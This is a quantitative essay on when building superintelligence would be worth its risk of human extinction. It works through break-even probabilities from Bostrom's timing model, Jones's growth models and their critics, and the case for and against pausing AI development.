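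Without discounting, gains from ordinary medicine make surprisingly little difference. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 200, the break-even probability would still be as high as 86%, because 200 years is small next to 1,400. With a 3% discount rate, it would fall from 44% to 12%, and even a rise to 100 years would cut it to 23%. This is because discounting puts most of the value in the next few decades, which ordinary medicine would already provide.

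Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing therapy could push the best launch date back considerably, and he models a sudden fall in the death rate. One commenter complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, though he treats other uncertainties thoroughly. The complaint is fair, but a modest probability wouldn't change much. If there were a 10% chance that medicine alone would soon deliver the full 1,400 years, the discounted break-even probability would fall only from 44% to 40%. The objection matters much only if a breakthrough is likely, and Bostrom observed in his replies that technical progress on longevity has so far been slow.

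#### Children and descendants

People who exist now care about more than how long they will live. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. Bostrom's model leaves out these wishes, so it is incomplete even as an account of existing people's interests.

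Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He thinks that concern for family may roughly cancel out, because some people would wait for the sake of their grandchildren and others would hurry for the sake of their parents. No similar preference offsets the wish for the world not to end, which Bostrom left for a separate analysis of extinction risk. He said that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and regards it as one component of a more plausible view.

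Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own life, and humanity survives if nobody builds superintelligence. Without discounting, survival is then worth an extra 40 years, and the break-even probability falls only from 97% to 94%. With a 3% discount rate, it falls from 44% to 28%. To bring the undiscounted break-even down to 10%, the person would have to value humanity's survival as much as 12,200 years of their own life, which a parent who would die for a child might not find absurd.

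Another commenter applied the model to earlier generations. They were mortal too, so by its reasoning they should have gambled everything on the slimmest chance of a very long life, and people now alive would probably never have been born. Someone else answered that falling birth rates and rising emissions show how little people care about distant generations, and cited a survey in which participants, asked in the most straightforward way, did not find extinction uniquely bad. People may give future generations little weight, but Bostrom's model gives them none, and this evidence doesn't show that people do the same.

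When people can choose to wait, even a little concern for future generations can greatly lengthen the best delay. One commenter reprogrammed Bostrom's basic timing model for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, purely selfish people would do best to wait about eight months, which gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The less selfish people would wait 11 years and have a life expectancy of 1,008 years. The risk of extinction at launch would then be about 6%, compared with about 19% if they launched after eight months.

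#### Consent

Patients decide whether to have surgery, and the mathematician Olle Häggström, whose views on AI owe a lot to Bostrom's earlier work, was dismayed that the paper doesn't mention consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, he admits that asking for everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition, but thinks it is reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before the most momentous action in history. Yudkowsky and Soares complain more narrowly that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure.

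Häggström also doubts that the model describes what anyone wants. He expects that the average person, if asked what risk of being killed in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Someone could reply that people are confused about their own interests and would be better off if decisions followed the calculation instead of their opinions. Häggström calls this paternalism, and he isn't willing to accept it when it means a 95% chance that everyone dies.

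He also objects that the paper reads like a case for hurrying, while its disclaimers let Bostrom answer any critic by saying that he was only working out what the person-affecting view implies. This objection has some merit. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, yet he also sums it up as advice to move quickly to highly capable AI and then perhaps slow down before deploying it. A reader who remembers the surgery and the 97% but forgets the assumptions will take away a recommendation that the paper doesn't establish.

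Häggström's prediction about the average person is a plausible guess. The Australian survey doesn't test it, because most people supported a ten-year delay but the question didn't mention a permanent one.

Bostrom replied to the complaint about consent that a patient who gets the final say still benefits from knowing the odds, and that one can analyse a choice without settling who should make it. He is right that consent and expected value are separate questions, but a rule about consent determines whose break-even matters. If people voted purely on their own break-evens, a simple majority would approve a launch only when the risk was below the median break-even. Unanimity would require the risk to be below the lowest break-even, and some people's is zero. The threshold for a solid majority would be somewhere in between. The 97% break-even for an average lifespan doesn't determine any of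 these thresholds.

### Counting future generations

On the impersonal view, the 1,400 years hardly matter. What matters is whether there is a long future at all and how good it is. Let $V_1$ be the value of the future if superintelligence goes well, and $V_0$ the value of a future in which humanity survives without ever building it. Let $S$ be the chance of surviving without it. ($S$ is a probability here, whereas in the earlier formula it was the value of not building.) If extinction is worth nothing, building beats never building when

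$$(1-p)\,V_1 > S\,V_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p < 1-\frac{S\,V_0}{V_1}.$$

This break-even depends on the value of the two futures only through the ratio $V_0/V_1$, so multiplying both values by a trillion leaves it unchanged. Counting the trillions of future lives that extinction would prevent doesn't necessarily make the break-even tiny, though people often assume it does, because never building superintelligence might also forgo a great deal of future value.

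Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of surviving without superintelligence. If the future would be just as good without it, the break-even probability is 1%. If the future would be half as good, the break-even rises to about 50%, and if a tenth as good, to about 90%. A future without superintelligence could be that much worse if, for example, people never cured most diseases or never settled other star systems.

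The chance of survival may also be well below 99%, because the risk from other dangers would keep accumulating if superintelligence were never built. If those dangers had a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years. With $S = 0.37$ and equally good futures, the break-even is 63%. This assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove those dangers. Bostrom expects it to reduce many of them, but it might also create new ones.

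The break-even probability is tiny only if humanity is almost certain to survive without superintelligence and would do almost as well without it. Both are possible, but nobody has a good way to measure $V_0/V_1$, so two people who agree completely about the risk could reasonably have break-even probabilities of 1% and 90%.

The comparison with building later is different because success is worth nearly the same in both cases. If humanity builds superintelligence in 20 years instead of today, it loses 20 years out of a future that might last for millions. The ratio that was hard to measure is then almost exactly one, so the decision depends on whether the chance of success now is higher than the chance of surviving the wait and then succeeding.

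Suppose the risk is 10% today and would fall to 5% after 20 years of safety work, with the same 0.1% a year risk from other dangers. Building now succeeds with probability 90%. Waiting succeeds with probability $0.98 \times 0.95$, or about 93%, so waiting is better. Even a century of waiting would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20% to 10%. On the person-affecting view, waiting that long would be a very bad choice, since nearly everyone who counts would be dead before the launch.

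The two views differ most clearly in how much one more year of waiting must reduce the risk. In Bostrom's undiscounted model, one person in forty dies each year, so if the current risk is 10%, another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than about 2.2 percentage points. On the impersonal view, with other dangers at 0.1% a year, a reduction of just over 0.09 points is enough. Individual deaths still count as losses on this view, but they are tiny compared with the whole future.

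Even so, further waiting lowers humanity's chances once safety work is too slow to outpace the other dangers. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the progress of safety work against those dangers. Binder was surprised by how easily launching AGI at a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, but stressed that any such figure is very speculative. According to Binder, selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction. A technique that makes a launch safer could also persuade such an actor to launch sooner, while the risk is still high enough that humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

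## The break-even probability when the benefit is economic growth

Bostrom measures the benefit of superintelligence in years of life, but economists more often measure it in income. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for much faster growth. Consumption per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Suppose AI would raise that to 10%, but might kill everyone. The highest risk that a planner should accept, if the goal is for people's lives to go as well as possible, ranges from about 2% to over 90%, depending mostly on how much we assume people gain from getting richer once they are already rich.

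### What extra consumption is worth

A utility function assigns each level of consumption a number for how good it is to live a year at that level. An extra dollar matters less to people the more they already have. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, $\gamma$, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. Each doubling of consumption divides that value by $2^\gamma$. A coefficient of 1, which corresponds to logarithmic utility, halves it, a coefficient of 2 cuts it to a quarter, and a coefficient of 3 cuts it to an eighth.

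The same coefficient also describes attitudes to gambling. Suppose a coin flip would either double someone's consumption for life or reduce it for life. With a coefficient of 1, they would risk losing up to half of it, with 2 up to a third, and with 3 up to about a quarter.

Jones uses the standard formula

$$u(c) = \bar u + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad u(c) = \bar u + \ln c \ \text{ when } \gamma = 1.$$

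Here $c$ is consumption, with the present American average of about \$40,000 set to 1. Being dead has a utility of zero, so the constant $\bar u$ determines how much better it is to be alive than dead. Jones sets $\bar u$ using the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Someone who would pay \$1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk values a statistical life at \$10 million, a typical American figure. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is \$250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption. A year of life today therefore has a utility of 6, whatever the coefficient is.

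| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility, $\gamma = 1$ | Utility, $\gamma = 2$ | Utility, $\gamma = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.69 | 6.5 | 6.38 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 6.9 | 6.495 |
| 55 | 10.0 | 6.98 | 6.4998 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |

Utility has a ceiling when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is above 1. At a coefficient of 2, a life of unlimited consumption is only a sixth better than an average American life today, so the possible gain from growth is much smaller than the loss from extinction. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so fast enough growth can compensate for a very large risk of extinction.

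### A one-off risk

In one of Jones's two models, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and all the risk comes at the moment of adoption. The break-even probability for a coefficient of 2 takes only a few lines to work out.

At that coefficient, a year at consumption $c$ is worth $7 - 1/c$. If consumption grows at rate $g$, then $1/c$ shrinks at the same rate. Jones discounts future years at an effective 2% a year, of which 1% is the death rate and 1% is time preference after allowing for births. Adding up all future years gives a value per person alive today of

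$$\frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02+g}.$$

Without AI, $g$ is 2%:

$$\frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02+0.02} = 350 - 25 = 325.$$

With AI, $g$ is 10%:

$$\frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02+0.10} = 350 - 8.3 = 341.7.$$

Adopting AI is worthwhile if $(1-p)\times 341.7 > 325$, so the break-even is

$$p = 1 - \frac{325}{341.7} \approx 4.9\%.$$

The future would be worth 350 if everyone were at the ceiling from the start. With ordinary growth it is already worth 325, and growing five times as fast adds only about 17.

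Jones also considers a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite as soon as the planner adopts AI. The value with AI is then the full 350, and the break-even probability rises only to $1 - 325/350$, or 7.1%. Compared with no growth at all, an immediate move from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven. Ordinary growth would have provided half of that gain anyway, which halves the break-even to one in fourteen.

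#### When AI also lowers the death rate

An AI that could raise growth to 10% might well cure diseases too. Suppose it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The discount rate falls to 1.5%, and the value with AI becomes

$$\frac{7}{0.015} - \frac{1}{0.015+0.10} \approx 458.$$

The break-even probability is then 29%. Nearly all of the increase comes from longer lives. If AI halved the death rate but didn't speed up growth, the break-even would still be about 26%.

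A second century of life is as good per year as the first, whereas income brings less benefit with each doubling. Jones says longer life is "in the same units" as existential risk because both change how many years people live. Bostrom's 97% arises for the same reason, but he assumes a much larger gain in lifespan and no discounting.

These are Jones's break-even probabilities for the one-off model:

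| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If the coefficient is 1 or less, the break-even probability for a singularity is 100%, so the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one of his reasons for preferring coefficients above 1.

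### A yearly risk and a chosen running time

In Jones's other model, the risk continues for as long as AI is running, and the planner decides when to switch it off. Each year of running it raises consumption by a proportion $g$ and brings a probability $\delta$ that everyone dies. If $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, the planner should keep going as long as

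$$\delta \times v(c) < g.$$

A year of life is worth 6 times a person's annual consumption today. This multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and an extra dollar matters less to them. If AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the planner should stop using it when the multiple reaches 10.

With logarithmic utility, $v(c) = 6 + \ln c$, which reaches 10 when consumption has grown about 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% annual growth. The chance that everyone dies during those years is $1 - e^{-0.4}$, or 33%, which is the source of Jones's widely quoted one-in-three risk.

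With a coefficient of 2, $v(c) = 7c - 1$, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than now. The planner runs AI for 4.5 years and accepts a total risk of 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the planner runs AI for 2.4 years and accepts a total risk of 2%.

At a risk of 2% a year, the planner should never switch AI on, even with logarithmic utility. A 2% chance of losing something worth 6 times consumption is an expected loss of 12% of consumption, which is more than the 10% that AI would add. All three planners should start only if the yearly risk is below $10\%/6$, or about 1.7%, so in this model risk aversion determines how long to run AI but not whether to start.

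Real estimates fall on both sides of some of these thresholds. Hubinger's figure, about 1.05% a year, is close to Jones's first case. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts imply about 0.2% a year up to 2050 if progress is rapid, though for a less severe outcome than extinction. At 0.2%, a planner with a coefficient of 2 would run AI for 20 years instead of 4.5, but would again accept a total risk of about 4%. With logarithmic utility, the planner would run it for 440 years and accept a total risk of 58%, which is hard to take seriously as advice.

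### If growth continues without AI

In the running-time model, switching AI off ends all growth, which makes AI look better than it should. Tom Houlden corrected this in a forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024; "EAs" are effective altruists). In his version, consumption grows by 2% a year whenever AI is off, and people face the risk year by year instead of all at once. With nearly logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 1%, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk the planner accepts from 31% to 14%.

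Houlden describes most of the other effects as modest. They are modest in years of running time, but the change can still decide whether to start AI at all. With a coefficient of 2 and Jones's effective discount rate of 2%, the highest yearly risk worth accepting falls from about 1.7% to 0.6%. A planner who would have run AI for 4.5 years at a yearly risk of 1% should now leave it off. The threshold falls because AI adds eight points of growth instead of ten, ordinary growth would soon have supplied much of the benefit, and extinction would destroy a richer future.

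Houlden also lets safety improve during a delay. In these calculations, AI brings 30% growth and starts with a yearly risk of 1%, which a six-month pause cuts to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause usually does slightly more harm than good because it postpones very rapid growth. It helps only if risk aversion is low and either the planner discounts the future little or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. In the best case, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27%.

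The planner can also choose how long to pause, and the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. Houlden's examples include a pause of five years, which lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and one of 13 years, which lowers it to 0.27%. The post originally found that planners with higher risk aversion shouldn't pause at all. In August 2025 Houlden added a note to report that the code for these results had contained an error and that corrected code found more cases where a pause is optimal. The original table is therefore poor evidence against pausing.

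The option of waiting also greatly lowers the break-even probability in Jones's one-off model. With a coefficient of 2 and 10% growth, adopting AI ten years later forgoes only about 1.6% of the value of adopting it successfully today. If those ten years would halve the risk, adopting AI today is best only when today's risk is below about 2.7%. Between 2.7% and 4.9%, adopting it today is better than never adopting it but worse than waiting.

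### Is risk aversion really that high?

The low break-even probabilities depend on a coefficient of 2 or 3, and there is evidence for a lower one. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025), a set of comments on a later Jones paper, points out that the coefficient determines how the value of life should change with income. In Jones's model, if someone's consumption rises by 1%, the value they put on a year of life should rise by

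$$\gamma + \frac{1}{v} \text{ per cent.}$$

With $v = 6$ and a coefficient of 2, the dollar value of a year of life rises by about 2.2% for each 1% increase in consumption, and a person with twice the average consumption should value a year of life at more than four times as many dollars. The studies Lashkari cites found a rise of only 0.5% to 1% for each 1% increase in income, so doubling income at most doubles the value. That implies a coefficient between about 0.3 and 0.8.

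If the coefficient is five sixths, which corresponds to the top of that range, the break-even probability for 10% growth in the one-off model is 80%. At the bottom of the range, the value of the future with AI is infinite, so the planner should accept any probability of catastrophe below 100%.

This is a serious problem for the low cutoffs. Jones can reply that macroeconomists commonly use coefficients above 1 for other reasons. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024) gives a measured value of around 1.5, at which the break-even probability for 10% growth is about 10%. The pay people demand for slightly riskier jobs is also doubtful evidence about how to value the risk of human extinction. But rejecting a coefficient below 1 because it implies that people should gamble with everyone's lives means choosing the input partly for the answer it gives. Someone who does that already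 has a view, independent of the model, about how much risk is acceptable.

The formula also uses a single coefficient to describe both how people feel about gambles and how much they care about future people who will be richer than they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same kind of function, calls applying it to existential risk "uncharted territory".

The ceiling on utility is also open to question. Houlden reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that someone with unlimited money today can live better than someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago, because there are now medicines and electronics to buy. New products may therefore raise the ceiling. If AI raised it from 7 to 14 while ordinary growth left it at 7, the break-even probability for a singularity would be 54% instead of 7.1%. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues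 that consumption, total utility and survival leave out much of what makes a life good, which could raise or lower the break-even probability.

### The value of life and future generations

Changing the value of a year of life affects the break-even probability less than changing the coefficient does. At a coefficient of 2 and 10% growth, halving the value from six years of consumption to three raises the break-even from 4.9% to 8.7%. Doubling the value from six years to twelve lowers the break-even to 2.6%.

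Jones took the figure from the United States, but poorer people have more to gain from growth. On the same utility curve, the break-even probability is 10% for someone who consumes half the American average and 2.4% for someone who consumes twice the average. Most people in the world consume less than half the American average, so a planner for the whole world would probably accept more risk than a planner for Americans.

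Jones's economic model gives weight to future generations, because it adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, including people not yet born today. But the formula uses only the difference between the rate of time preference and the birth rate, which is 1%. A planner who discounts at 2% a year and counts newborns arriving at 1% a year has the same difference as one who discounts at 1% and ignores newborns. The person-affecting and impersonal views can therefore give the same break-even probability in this model.

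Giving the future more weight lowers the break-even probability if AI only makes people richer. With a coefficient of 2, cutting the effective discount rate from 2% to 0.55% lowers the singularity cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%, and the cutoff approaches zero as the rate does. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%.

Part of that jump comes from population growth, because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed while fewer people die. He also gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live. With no discounting, the planner in this example should accept up to a 50% risk. Whether one finds this plausible depends on whether one thinks a population twice as large is twice as good. harsimony assumed instead that AI doubles population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The break-even probability was 52% when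 every extra person counted equally, and 8% when each extra person added less value than the one before.

Jones's model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and that their view would lower the cutoffs. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one reason to consider extinction worse: people who care about their descendants can partly insure against their own death by having children, but not against extinction. If extinction added a further loss as large as the whole value of the future with AI, every break-even probability in the model would halve, with 4.9% becoming 2.4% and 29% becoming 14.5%.

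### Slower growth and more than one decision-maker

Jones chose 10% growth as a deliberately generous assumption about AI, and his later work suggests that the gains may come slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he argues that "weak links", the tasks that AI can't yet do, hold back everything that depends on them. Even unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2% richer, because software is about 2% of the economy. In Jones's simulations, growth is 2.3% to 3% a year if AI continues past patterns of automation, and 4.7% to 13% a year in the decades to 2055 if every task instead improves as fast as computer chips have.

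At 3% growth and a coefficient of 2, the one-off break-even probability falls from 4.9% to 1.5%. If growth reaches 10%, but not until 20 years after the planner takes the risk, the break-even is 2.3%. Jones warns that weak links may also speed up the harm, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

The people who build AI may not apply the planner's rule. In a 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones suggested that entrepreneurs may be less risk-averse than other people. But even a company with ordinary attitudes to risk has different incentives from the planner. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two rival firms whose profits grow with their technology until a disaster ends them. If the rival's technology stays fixed, a firm gains from continuing as long as its profits grow faster than the yearly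 risk. A firm whose profits would grow by 10% should therefore accept a yearly risk of up to 10%, about six times the 1.7% that Jones's planner would accept. The firm's limit is higher because it counts only its lost profit, while the planner values a lost year at six times what people consume in it.

Competition can push the firms further than a monopolist would go, because in the model a firm facing a more advanced rival gains proportionally more profit from improving its own technology. Fudenberg and Koh find that if neither firm can quickly tell when the other has stopped, both may continue until disaster is certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which the winner takes everything. A catastrophe hits both competitors whichever of them causes it, so the harm cancels out when each decides whether to deploy first. Even a risk far above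 the planner's break-even would then not make either competitor stop.

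## How the level of risk sets the value of a pause

A pause is a temporary stop or slowdown in developing more capable AI. It gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer before anyone launches it, but it also postpones the benefits, and people go on dying in the meantime. High risk favours a pause because there is more risk for safety work to remove, and because less is lost by delaying a launch that would probably have failed anyway.

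### The waiting rule

Let $P$ be the probability of catastrophe if the launch happens now, and $k$ the share of that risk that a year of safety work removes. Let $h$ be the hazard rate of waiting, meaning the chance per year of losing the benefits before the launch. Launching now succeeds with probability $1-P$. Waiting a year and then launching succeeds with probability

$$(1-h)\,\big(1-(1-k)P\big).$$

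Multiplying this out and dropping the tiny product of $h$, $k$ and $P$, waiting is better when

$$kP > h(1-P), \qquad\text{or}\qquad P > \frac{h}{h+k}.$$

The left side of the first inequality is how much the year of waiting lowers the risk, in percentage points. The right side is the chance that a launch now would have succeeded but the wait spoils it.

Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. If the only harm from waiting is a 0.1% yearly chance that something else wipes out humanity, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to about 1%, which takes about 29 years from a starting risk of 20%. If the harm is instead ordinary mortality, which Bostrom sets at one person in 40 each year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to about 20%.

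Every ordinary death counts towards $h$ on the person-affecting view, while only extinction (or something equally permanent) counts on the impersonal view. People who hold different views of value can therefore disagree by decades about when to launch, even if they agree on the risk and on the speed of safety work.

Binder's model, which counts only extinction, has the same optimum. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. If the chance of success is 80% and waiting another year would add two percentage points, the proportional improvement is 2.5%, so waiting is worthwhile if the background hazard for that year is below 2.5%.

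Waiting a year is therefore worthwhile at any level of risk if it cuts that risk by more than $h$ percentage points. It also follows that if the hazard never falls towards zero, humanity should eventually launch even a very dangerous system, since waiting forever would make extinction certain. But the rule covers only the next year, and if safety research is about to speed up, waiting can be right even when that year alone isn't worth it.

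The table gives the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile, and the best length of wait for two starting risks. The figures for ordinary mortality come from Bostrom's exact formula, which treats the risk as falling continuously and counts the years people live while they wait, so the 20% figure becomes 19%.

| Share of risk removed each year | Ordinary mortality: stop at | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Extinction hazard of 0.1%: stop at | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
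|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 9% | 79 years | 170 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 0.14% | 7.1 years | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 0.04% | 2.7 years | 3.1 years |

The smallest figures assume that researchers can go on removing the same share of the risk however little is left, which is doubtful.

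A hazard of 0.1% a year may be too high for risks other than AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for natural disasters, nuclear war, environmental damage and pandemics, including engineered ones, which add up to less than 4% a century, or under 0.04% a year. The paper's guess is that superintelligence launched in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk and that safety work lowers this by about one percentage point a year. Even if safety work removed only 1/25 as much, a delay would still lower the total risk.

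The hazard also depends on which technologies people have during the pause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, so nearly all of $h$ comes from human activity. They argue that slowing technology down can raise the total risk if the danger comes from living at a certain level of technology, because people then spend more years at that level. An example is a level where many people can engineer a pathogen and few can stop one. If the danger comes from introducing new technology, the effect of slowing down is ambiguous.

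Superintelligence seems to belong mostly in the second category, though a pause could leave the world stuck with AI that is good at helping attackers but not yet at defence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is also about slowing all technology equally. A pause on AI alone would let work on vaccines and disease detection continue.

### Bostrom's timing results

Bostrom finds that the best wait is longest when safety progress is fairly slow, because fast progress soon finishes the work and waiting gains nothing if there is no progress. From a starting risk of 80%, the best wait is 14 years when safety work removes 1% or 10% of the risk a year, but less than five years when it removes half. Häggström was alarmed that launching immediately is sometimes the best choice in the model at a risk of 95%. In the basic version, this happens only when safety work removes none of the risk. If it removes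 even 0.1% a year, the best wait from 95% is 17 years.

Life expectancy after a successful launch, which produced the 97% break-even for launching now or never, hardly affects the stopping point once people can wait. If safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, raising that life expectancy from 1,400 years to a million moves the stopping point only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Longer lives increase the loss from dying while waiting, but they increase the loss from a failed launch by nearly the same proportion.

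Discounting lengthens the waits. At 3% a year, the stopping point falls to about 15%, and the best wait for a starting risk of 20% grows from eight months to 2.6 years. The change is much larger when progress is slow. If safety work removes 1% of the risk a year and the starting risk is 50%, it is best to launch immediately without discounting, but to wait 29 years with it. If life after the launch is twice as good, immediate launch becomes best in both cases. But with 10% yearly progress and a 3% discount rate, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching at a risk above 34%, because waiting would improve the odds of getting it.

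The death rate in these models is too high for judging a short pause. Bostrom gives everyone a one in 40 chance of dying each year, so that people live another 40 years on average. That would mean 205 million deaths a year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the population. The actual rate is lower because most deaths come late in life and the world's population is fairly young. With a death rate of 0.76% and safety work removing 10% of the risk a year, the waiting rule's stopping point is a risk of about 7%, and the wait from 20% is nearer ten years than eight months. The true wait would be somewhat shorter because the people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged. Even so, many of the delays he recommends are probably too short, on his own view of what matters.

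#### A short pause just before the launch

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system directly. In one scenario, the system is ready now and the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. He assumes a 3% discount rate, some aversion to risk, and a life twice as good after a successful launch.

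The best pause is then 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Each of these pauses ends at a point when the assumed progress slows down, so the assumed timetable determines the length of the best pause about as much as the level of risk does. A pause of 1.3 years would nearly halve the risk, from 20% to about 10.5%.

If the system is ten years away and safety work removes only 5% of the risk a year until then, Bostrom's planner would rather have the system immediately. If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to build the system as fast as possible, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years before it would otherwise have been ready.

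This is the numerical basis for Bostrom's advice to hurry first and slow down later, and it is weak. The rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured how much faster safety research goes when researchers have the finished system. The model also places all the danger at launch, but a superintelligence could do harm while people were still studying it. And a developer might not be able to wait 1.3 years, since Bostrom says that any company's lead is only a few months.

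### Pausing at a 5% risk

Lukas Gloor (2024), in *AI pause can be the best course of action*, disagrees with critics who say a pause would make sense only if catastrophe were very likely. He puts the risk at 70% but argues that a pause could be right even at 5%. If there were a robust argument that a five-year pause would cut the risk from 5% to 4%, he writes, pausing would clearly be good, though very unfortunate for the people who would die preventable deaths in those years. He thinks people argue too much about the baseline risk and too little about whether a pause would reduce it.

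He is right that the risk needn't be above 50%, but "clearly" is too strong if only people now alive count. For 8.2 billion people, one percentage point of risk is 82 million expected deaths. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people die in five years. The pause saves more lives only if AI would have prevented fewer than about 26% of those deaths.

A five-year pause would delay every later treatment by five years, so it could lead to deaths even if new treatments spread too slowly for AI to prevent many deaths in its first five years. If cures would otherwise arrive ten years after a launch, the pause would delay them until the fifteenth year, and people they could have saved would die in between. The number of these deaths depends on the share of deaths that AI could eventually prevent, which would be about nine in ten if AI gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.

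If AI would have prevented all 310 million deaths, the pause has to remove about 3.8 percentage points of risk to break even. Gloor's pause removes a fifth of the risk, which equals 3.8 points when the starting risk is about 19%. The break-even starting risk falls to about 16% after allowing for the chance that the launch would have failed and AI would have saved nobody. At a starting risk of 50%, the same cut would save 820 million lives in expectation, far more than the 310 million that AI could have saved without the delay.

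Counting deaths ignores how many years each person loses, so it understates the value of a pause if AI would extend life only modestly. The victims of a catastrophe would lose 40 years each on average, while most people who die in any five-year period are old. If AI would have given each of the 310 million people who die during the pause less than about ten more years, the pause saves more years of life than it loses, even at a 5% risk.

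Above all, the sum leaves out future people. On the impersonal view, if other extinction risks total 0.1% a year, waiting five years lowers humanity's chance of survival by about half a percentage point, so a pause that cuts AI risk by a full point is worth it. Someone between the two views might care about both existing people and humanity's survival. Ignoring the other extinction risks, they would favour the pause if they valued humanity's future at least as much as about 23 billion lives, which is less than three times the present population. Many people who don't think of themselves as caring about the far future would probably value it that highly.

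### How a pause can do harm

Delay is the only harm of a pause considered so far. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could cause other harm, such as a recession that sets people against each other or a backlash that leaves safety researchers with less influence. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these is. He also mentions possible good side effects, such as more money for safety research from people who want an alternative to pausing.

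In the waiting rule, the harmful side effects add to $h$. Suppose they add a 1% chance each year of losing the benefits for good, and safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. The stopping point then rises from 20% to 26% with Bostrom's ordinary mortality, and from 1% to 10% with an extinction hazard of 0.1%. So the people with the most reason to support a long pause should also worry the most about how well governments would run it.

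A careful developer who pauses may let a careless rival launch first. Suppose a year's pause would cut the careful developer's risk from 10% to 8%, while the rival's launch would carry a 30% risk. The pause then increases the overall risk if it has more than about a 9% chance of letting the rival launch first. Now suppose the pause would cut the careful developer's risk from 40% to 32%, and the rival's risk is 60%. The pause is then worthwhile up to about a 29% chance of the rival launching first, so a higher overall risk makes the pause easier to justify here too.

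Bostrom thinks the safest pause is one in which the leading company uses up its lead, because that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A national moratorium can last longer, but an exemption for national security might move the work into the military. An international agreement could also stop rivals, but it would need an enforcement system, which brings its own dangers.

If companies keep making chips and researchers keep improving algorithms during a pause, AI may advance explosively when the pause ends, before society has had any practice with weaker systems. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk and the sudden jump afterwards raises the remaining risk by a ninth, the risk returns to its original level. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can control who builds it. Limiting chips and algorithms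 would reduce this danger but make the pause a much larger intervention.

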